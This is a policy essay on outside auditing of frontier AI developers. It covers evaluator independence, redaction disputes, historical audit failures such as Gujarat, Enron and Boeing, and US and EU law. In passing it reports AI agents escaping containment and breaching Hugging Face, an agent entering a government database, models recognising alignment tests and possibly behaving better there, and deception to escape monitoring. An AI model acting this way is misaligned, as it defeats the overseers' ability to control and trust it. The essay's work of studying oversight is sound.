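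METR had much better access for a second review, published two weeks later. It covered the same report's section on the danger that AI could speed up AI research beyond people's ability to control it. Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is closer to an audit finding, because METR was comparing evidence from inside the company with a threshold the company had set beforehand.

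METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence for this inadequate. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a separate report on whether the same model might sabotage people's work. It judged the risk of catastrophe very low but not negligible, and said its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

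METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all four reviews, though sometimes for reasons that were not part of Anthropic's argument. Reporting only that METR confirmed Anthropic's assessment would be accurate but would leave out most of what METR found. The March review also relied on a kind of evidence that no auditor will have for an unreleased model.

Anthropic has also started to let METR staff work inside the company. On 15 October, five days before the misalignment review came out, it announced that it had begun giving six of them company computers, a place to work, and nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. These embedded evaluators can follow up an odd result the same day instead of negotiating for another document. Like resident inspectors at nuclear plants,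 they may also grow close to the people they work beside.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents escaped in July and went on to breach Hugging Face, two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out a short investigation of what had gone wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work.

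According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation of the breach, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions, agreed with OpenAI in advance, and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

The three investigators had only six days, or 18 person-days in total, to examine an incident in which several agents had acted together over several days. Investigators learn what to ask as they work, so a fixed list of questions is reasonable at the start but limiting later. If they had found on the fourth day that a manager had ignored a warning, the terms might not have let them pursue it. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors adjust the scope as new issues emerge.

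The worst restriction was probably that the investigators couldn't query the model. They could study records of what the agents had done and written, but they couldn't put the model back in a similar situation and change one detail at a time. For example, they couldn't tell it plainly that the systems around it were real and see whether it still went ahead. Experiments like that help distinguish a model that misunderstood its situation from one that didn't care, and the two problems need different fixes.

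The investigation was still worthwhile. OpenAI gave outsiders access within weeks, and they published a detailed account while the incident was still news. But they had agreed to investigate the agents' behaviour, whereas an auditor would have had to assess whether OpenAI's precautions had met any standard.

### Models that suspect a test

AI auditors have to worry that a model will behave better during a test, because it may work out that someone is testing it. In December 2026, the British institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

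The 96 percent figure makes good behaviour harder to interpret. If a model refuses to cheat in 1,000 tests but suspects a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 resemble the conditions in which people will use it. The 960 results aren't necessarily false, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it would anywhere else.

METR raised this in its March review, where its main disagreement with Anthropic was over how much the alignment tests could detect. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and recommended studying the problem more deeply. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

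More tests of the same kind won't help, since the model can recognise those too. An auditor can learn more from records of real work, where the model had no sign that it was being tested, which is another reason for access to a company's internal logs. White-box access may also help if researchers can find and suppress the internal signals that a model has recognised a test. But the lie detection results are a reason for caution, because a tool that works on the cases researchers built for it may fail on real ones.

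### Is there a science to audit against?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that auditors of frontier AI have well-established standards for assessing the risk that humans lose control of it. Financial auditors, by comparison, can rely on more than a century of agreement about what counts as a profit. Cotra was one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face breach and wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

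Cotra objects that auditors have little to verify yet. Companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to prove or disprove, and no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor who certified a company under these conditions would be presenting an opinion as a measurement.

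Cotra thinks outsiders should spend most of their effort producing evidence. Like scientists, they would form hypotheses about a risk, test them inventively and publish as much of the underlying data as possible. Competing developers could then copy whatever worked. Independent scientists could join a debate that secrecy now largely keeps them out of, and could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra writes that a careful reader of the Hugging Face report should be able to interpret the evidence about as well as the investigators, although they published their methods without their prompts or code.

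One reply is that much of an audit does not depend on unsettled science. It involves ordinary questions of fact, such as whether test environments were sealed, who could copy a model's file, and whether the company told the victims of a breach. Mistakes of this kind contributed to Anthropic's incidents, and auditors in other industries have methods for finding them. Cotra's argument is about loss of control, and the essay accepts that verifying commitments is a valuable goal for outsiders.

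Another reply is that audits can help build the missing science. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and expect standards to improve as auditors learn from real incidents. Such audits would overlap considerably with the investigations that Cotra wants. But a standard written too early could be hard to change. If a regulator had required good scores on a particular alignment test in 2025, companies would have trained their models to pass it, and might still be doing so after researchers had stopped trusting it.

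Brundage and colleagues disagree more sharply with Cotra over publication. They argue that many important details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them, so the public needs auditors it can trust. Cotra doesn't want readers to have to trust an evaluator's judgement on hard scientific questions, but accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

Six weeks after the essay appeared, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had unusually good access, but it reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted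 evidence, which readers can't judge for themselves, was open to more than one interpretation.

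## What keeps a paid auditor independent?

Anthropic could redact much of METR's best evidence because METR had seen it on Anthropic's terms. Commercial auditors usually depend on the companies they audit to choose and pay them, as well as to give them access. A company that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor the next year.

### What an honest report costs

An auditor who cared only about money would compare two risks. A critical report may lose the client and its future fees. A false report may come to light and bring a fine, a ban or the loss of other clients. The auditor tells the truth if the second risk costs more on average:

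chance of exposure × penalty > added chance of losing the client × future profit from the client

In this invented example, an auditor expects to earn $1 million a year from an AI developer for five years, or $5 million in total. An honest, critical report makes the developer 60 percentage points more likely to drop the auditor, so honesty costs the auditor $3 million on average. Lying carries a 5 percent chance of discovery, which would cost the auditor $20 million, so lying costs $1 million on average, $2 million less than honesty.

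A legislature could raise the penalty above the $60 million needed to deter lying, but an auditor that owns only $20 million can't lose more than that. Re-checking some of the auditor's work is more promising. If re-checks expose one false report in five, lying costs the auditor $4 million on average, which is more than honesty costs. Having somebody other than the developer choose the auditor works better still. A critical report then costs the auditor no future fees, so even the original 5 percent chance of exposure is enough to deter a false one.

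Honesty may also lose the auditor other clients. Suppose it has four more of the same size, and each becomes 15 percentage points more likely to leave once the auditor is known to be strict. Honesty then costs another $3 million, or $6 million in all, so re-checks that cost a lying auditor $4 million are too weak to deter lying.

Many auditors would tell the truth even if it made them lose money. But companies that can choose their auditors will tend to avoid those ones, so a market can fill up with lenient auditors without anyone paying a bribe.

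### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring heavily polluting plants to hire auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and doing one properly at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors can't have taken all the readings.

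For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit market for two years. They studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, randomly assigning 233 to a new system and leaving the other 240 to hire their own auditors as before.

In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

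Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles from their boilers. When engineers repeated the readings, 59 percent of the plants were over it. Auditors had put 73 percent of plants just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, but the engineers found only 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80 percent, to roughly one reading in twenty.

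The result isn't due to more honest audit firms volunteering for the new system, because some firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen them. Better pay doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor 26,000 rupees more per audit, while average pay rose by 21,000. An auditor who took the higher fee and skipped the readings would have made more money, unless the re-checks caught it.

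The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop relative to the normal variation in readings, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for such plants. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten plants in the sample. Honest reports would probably have had much less effect on pollution if nobody had acted on them.

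The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one had the largest effect. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor known for leniency would still attract clients despite the re-checks. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Its auditors reported that 39 percent of plants were just below the particle limit, while the engineers found 14 percent in that range. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

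### Company audits before and after Enron

American companies paid their own auditors long before the energy company Enron collapsed, and they still do. Enron hid debts in partnerships it kept off its books, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, about $27 million of it for consulting and other services. Andersen would have risked both its audit fees and these other fees if it had objected to Enron's accounts.

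Accounting firms were supposed to catch weak auditors by reviewing one another. A month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that its quality controls had passed a review by its rival Deloitte. Reviewers in such a system have a reason to be lenient, because another firm will soon review them.

Congress replaced this system in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that inspects and fines auditors under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Compulsory fees, mostly from listed companies, fund it. The same law banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and required a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor. But the company still pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, a requirement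 Congress did not adopt.

In 2024 the board still found at least one serious deficiency in 39 percent of the audits it inspected, down from 46 percent in 2023. At the four largest firms the share was 20 percent, down from 26. Such a deficiency means the auditor signed without enough evidence, not that the accounts were wrong. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

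Inspection seems to help. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, studied auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some countries kept the board's inspectors out. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely than those it could not to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in the client's financial controls.

Inspections work less well if the auditor knows which files the inspectors will open. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired staff from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, and obtained confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on training exams. The lists were leaked by people who had moved from the PCAOB to KPMG or hoped to.

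### Boeing engineers who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new aircraft design, but it lets some of the manufacturer's own engineers give much of that approval on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers, and they reported to the agency. From 2009 Boeing selected and managed them, in a unit that grew to about 1,500 people. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the unit. These engineers had more to lose by being strict than a commercial auditor does, because they risked their careers rather than one client.

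Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave false readings. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a House of Representatives committee report, found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had called the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing did not give the test result to the Federal Aviation Administration.

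The committee also found cases in which engineers acting for the FAA had not passed on safety concerns. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these engineers, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived undue pressure. But Boeing also admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots, neither of whom was acting as an inspector, had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Even a fully independent unit might have missed what they hid.

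Congress tightened the system in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each engineer and by banning interference with their work. But Boeing still paid the engineers, and in 2024 an expert panel found that although the company had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, it could still punish an engineer through salary decisions and by ranking them lower when choosing whom to lay off.

### A city law that few employers seemed to follow

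Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that use software to screen job applicants. An independent auditor must test the software for bias every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results online. The auditor mainly compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 20 percent of men and 15 percent of women, the women's score is 15 divided by 20, or 0.75. The law sets no pass mark, but a low score might help someone sue.

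For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which applies only if software replaces or substantially assists human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own software does. An employer with a bad audit result can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply and post nothing, and outsiders can't distinguish it from an employer that the law really doesn't cover.

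The city department that enforces the law made little effort to find violations. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the department had received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, it failed to send most of them to the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. In the model's terms, the chance of exposure was close to zero, so the auditors' independence mattered little.

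### How AI companies choose and pay evaluators

Six AI companies have told the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, so demand for audits is about to grow. The companies that have already started chose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's plants used to.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, in September, was Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic is paying for the work, although it said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be a bigger concern than the fee. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, so Accenture has a commercial interest in Claude's success, much as Andersen had a consulting business to protect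 at Enron.

METR doesn't take money from the companies it evaluates. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays METR nothing, and that METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. Its money comes from individuals, charities and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. METR therefore wouldn't lose fees by criticising Anthropic, but it could lose its access, which only Anthropic can grant.

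AEF-1 is a standard for independent evaluations that METR and several other evaluators use. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the standard can't stop the hope of future access from influencing a current evaluation. For an organisation that exists to evaluate frontier AI, being shut out by a leading developer could be worse than losing a large fee.

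OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, a non-profit research lab, shows how control over access could weaken an auditor's independence. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that starts in early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. The two plan a larger assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing its first report around the time OpenAI decides how much access to give it next.

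Transluce has some protection because it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI could still punish a critical report by offering less access, but it would have to do so in public, after emphasizing its openness to outside assessors.

A company can also try to buy its evaluator. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is another of OpenAI's four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but a sale at that price would be worth far more than any audit fee. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

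### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

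Until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what outside evaluators published, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learn how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential details, not to approve whole reports.

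Anthropic's position on new evaluators is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. A new evaluator may well make more mistakes, but Anthropic could correct those by commenting on a draft, without needing the right to approve it. New evaluators also have the most to prove to a client, so they are the most likely to give in to pressure from one.

METR got better terms on 15 October, when Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports but kept the right to redact information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of its models' design. Сизов (2026) adds in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. The wording was looser for at least one piece of METR's work, its November review of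 Anthropic's section on automated research. METR states there that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on what was missing.

OpenAI's terms are stricter. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the project covers at least one. Since the Hugging Face breach, these results have been among those the public most needs. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation. The committee can question the company about the report, but the public would have to trust it to do so.

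Apollo Research, a third OpenAI assessor, has a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the deal. Readers can then discount the conclusions, but they still don't have the missing evidence.

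### Why companies want some secrecy

The companies' fears are reasonable. An evaluator with an employee's access may see how a developer trains its models, which methods failed and how it divides its computing power. Knowing which methods failed could save a rival months. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and people who leave an evaluator may take jobs at another developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also notes that some safety information could help malicious actors. A detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards would help an attacker as well as an auditor.

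Secrecy also helps auditing. Companies would show evaluators less if everything evaluators saw could be published. Accountants and bank examiners see much that they never publish, and clients open their books partly for that reason.

The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. One person who had dealt with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For instance, figures on how much AI speeds up a developer's research would interest competitors and indicate how close the company is to losing control of that research. A rule that lets a company redact any valuable secret could therefore remove much of the evidence on one of the biggest risks.

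Reuters described two safeguards under discussion, both of which would have significant drawbacks. Having company staff watch the evaluators might prevent leaks, but employees would speak less freely with a colleague in the room. Barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time would protect secrets but split up a small group of experts. If the ban covered only individuals, METR could keep separate teams at Anthropic and OpenAI, as accounting firms do when they audit competitors.

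An evaluator could resolve some of the conflict by publishing details of a training method after a year or two, when they have lost much of their commercial value. Readers would still lack the evidence when it mattered most, so somebody outside the company with a duty to the public should see the full version immediately.

### What the open letter asks for

In September more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that sets out five conditions. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, and heads of organisations that would like to do such evaluations.

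The letter proposes that evaluators be independent and fully control their reports. It says a developer shouldn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. The ban on other business would probably rule out Accenture as an evaluator of Anthropic. The letter would allow an ordinary audit fee, but judging by the model, a fixed fee may also create pressure if the client can decline to renew the contract.

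The letter's second condition is that each company use several evaluators with different expertise, who can report where they disagree. Anthropic and OpenAI each have more than one. Having several helps most when two of them examine the same question. OpenAI's four evaluators mostly have different tasks, so one could be wrong without another noticing.

The third is openness about methods, findings and the terms of access. Companies could redact only for a limited time and only to protect a few critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. This right to redact is narrower than the one in Transluce's agreement, but what counts as "critical interests in intellectual property" is still very open to dispute. Evaluators could also speak directly to the company's board.

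Protection from retaliation comes fourth. The letter mentions lawsuits over unflattering reports and calls for funding that continues after them. It doesn't guarantee continued access, so a company could comply with it and still replace an evaluator it disliked. Its general language against retaliation arguably covers this, but a minimum term of access would be easier to enforce.

Finally, evaluators would get the same access as highly privileged employees and could talk to staff one-on-one. METR's access at Anthropic comes close. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation.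 Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Apollo's rule on conversations is particularly risky because an employee who wants to report a problem would normally prefer that the company not know, as the experience of workers at Boeing illustrates.

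### Donors, spouses and former colleagues

Some White House officials and AI executives think evaluators are too close to the leading AI companies, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Other critics dislike evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its donors fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Closeness to the companies might lead an evaluator to play down a danger, and ties to effective altruism might lead it to exaggerate one.

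Some of the ties are personal. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Even so, the marriage would be a conflict in any later work on OpenAI. An Anthropic employee had also left to join METR.

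*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between billionaires who invest in AI companies, the charities they fund and the evaluators those charities support. METR refuses company donations, but that doesn't remove these links, because a donor can own part of a developer without working for it. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil company investors funded the charity that paid for pollution checks.

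His map shows a structure that could create bias, but it doesn't show that a donor changed any finding. METR's reviews of Anthropic don't fit either accusation neatly, because METR accepted the company's main conclusions but criticised much of its evidence. The AI safety world is also small. Curi quotes the industry's view that people who have worked at frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models.

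Bak-Coleman quotes a useful test from METR's policy. Staff write down the full details of a possible conflict of interest and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. This test is weakened by the fact that staff have to guess what the outsider would think. Publishing the details would let outsiders judge for themselves.

Some gaps in the rules would be easy to close. Bak-Coleman finds that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. American law already makes a senior member of an audit team wait a year before taking a top finance job at the client. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols, so at least one developer accepts such rules in principle.

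### Applying Gujarat's remedies to AI

Random assignment is harder in AI because so few organisations can do the evaluations. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI already use the same evaluator, METR. A public body could still decide which evaluator assesses which developer, and let the company object to individuals on security grounds. Even without randomness, evaluators would then have much less reason to please the client.

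Pooling the money is simpler, and Anthropic says it would prefer that. A compulsory levy, like those that fund some regulators, could pay all the evaluators. But pooled money wouldn't protect their access, so developers would also have to guarantee each evaluator several years of it, with a security breach as the main reason to end it early.

A developer would have to save the exact version of the model and the logs that the first evaluator used, so that a second team, perhaps from Britain's AI Security Institute, could repeat a random fifth of the tests. These re-checks suit factual questions, such as whether a test environment was sealed. Whether a model has dangerous aims of its own is still a matter of judgement, so paying evaluators to agree with the second team could teach them to share its mistakes. Bonuses for accuracy should therefore be limited to questions of fact.

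None of this would help much if developers could ignore the results. Gujarat's dirtiest plants had reason to fear an honest report because the regulator could cut off their electricity. METR has no such power over Anthropic, which could accept all its findings without changing anything.

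## Which laws put public authority behind private audits?

A law could give METR's findings the force they now lack. It could require a developer to hire an auditor, open its records and fix the problems the auditor finds. It could also let a public body fine or stop a developer that refuses. Under most such laws, the state does little of the checking itself and mainly oversees the private bodies that do it, an approach called meta-regulation.

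The table compares the main American and European designs on five questions. The last three designs are bills that Congress had not passed by early December 2026.

| Design | Who sets the standard? | Who checks, and who picks and pays them? | What access must the company give? | Who sees the report? | Who can stop the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | Each company | An auditor the company hires | Whatever it agrees to | A committee of its board | Nobody, under the accord |
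| Federal pre-release framework (voluntary) | The government, partly in secret | The government | Up to 30 days with a model before release | Not public | Not public |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Each company, within a legal outline | No compulsory auditor | None to auditors | State offices; the public sees part | Nobody, but the attorney general can seek fines |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act, with details in the code | Evaluators the company picks; experts the Commission picks | Enough for a proper test; the Commission can demand source code | The AI Office; the public sees summaries | The Commission |
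| EU Digital Services Act | The Act | An auditor the platform picks and pays | Data, premises and answers to questions | The Commission; the public sees an edited version | The Commission can fine; a court can suspend a service in extreme cases |
| FRONTIER (revised) | No binding federal safety standard | Independent verification organisations | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | The government |
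| MONITOR | A new federal regulator | Independent verification organisations | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI | The government | The government's own evaluators | A place inside the company | The government | The Commerce Secretary |

### An auditor by New Year's Eve

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company sets up internal controls over its models, and an internal team checks that they work. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and a committee of independent directors receives all the reports. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally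 binding. He told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

The companies agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. Nobody has set a date for finishing an audit.

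The order of these dates is odd, because the auditor may be in place up to a month before the standards are. A company could sign a contract on December 31, meet both January deadlines and still have no audit report in June. Its directors may hold their first review with nothing from the auditor. If the auditor helps write the standards in January, it will later be checking its own work.

The accord still lets outsiders check on the companies. On 1 January a journalist can ask all six who their auditor is, and any company that can't name one will have broken a public promise. The signatories also accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

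### Rules that only participants can read

The US government also reviews some frontier models before release, under a voluntary framework that an executive order called for in June 2026. The framework was expected to set rules for government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The order makes the tests of hacking ability classified. The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework and will give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

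Secrecy about the tests is easy to defend, because a developer that knew the hacking tasks in advance could train its model to fail them, and attackers might learn from them too. But publishing the rules on who decides, how long a review may take and what happens after a bad result would not help attackers. Because those rules are secret, a company that wasn't invited to the meetings can't tell whether its next model falls within the framework, and a foreign government can't tell whether it is one of the "trusted partners" that will get early access.

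The review may also be less voluntary than its description suggests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, companies already need permission, but they have no published standard to meet and no procedure for appealing against a refusal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for strengthening the order, objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of evidence. The same objection applies to a secret review, because the public has to accept its conclusions without seeing the evidence.

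### Companies that write their own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies most fully to developers with revenue above $500 million a year that train models using very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that says, among other things, to what extent they used outside evaluators, but they can comply without using any.

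The approach resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no public agency has to approve a company's rules first. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of penalties by promising less. If it breaks its framework, it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 26 minutes.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends California's approach, which trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a role in verifying it. The paper argues that legislators don't yet know which precautions work, so a detailed law might entrench the wrong ones, while waiting would leave people exposed. The evidence companies disclose should help legislators write better laws. The paper accepts that California still has to strengthen its evaluation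 of companies and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

California's incident-reporting rules, as passed in 2025, are narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Losing control of a model generally counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring is a separate category, but it counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An incident like the one in Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a government database but hurt nobody, might not qualify.

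New York's RAISE Act follows much the same model and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An auditor could check whether developers keep the written commitments they make under these laws, but the California and New York laws don't require anyone to hire an auditor.

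### Europe's two sets of evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act.

Under the code, a developer must generally have qualified outsiders evaluate a model, in addition to doing its own testing. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar one already on the market, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of an adequate search. With so few qualified evaluators available, the second exception could matter a great deal. A developer that offered poor terms and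 received no applications might claim to have met its duty, and the AI Office would have to decide whether the search was genuine.

The developer chooses these evaluators, but the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if the company's documents don't settle whether the company is complying, or if the Commission suspects a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can demand access to the model through its ordinary interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code. It can then require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

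These powers make it less dangerous to let developers choose their own evaluators. A company that hires a lenient evaluator runs the risk that experts it didn't pick will repeat the work, as the college engineers did in Gujarat. The size of that risk depends on how often the Commission uses the power. Its enforcement powers are only four months old, its enforcement team is small, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

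### Audits that large platforms already undergo

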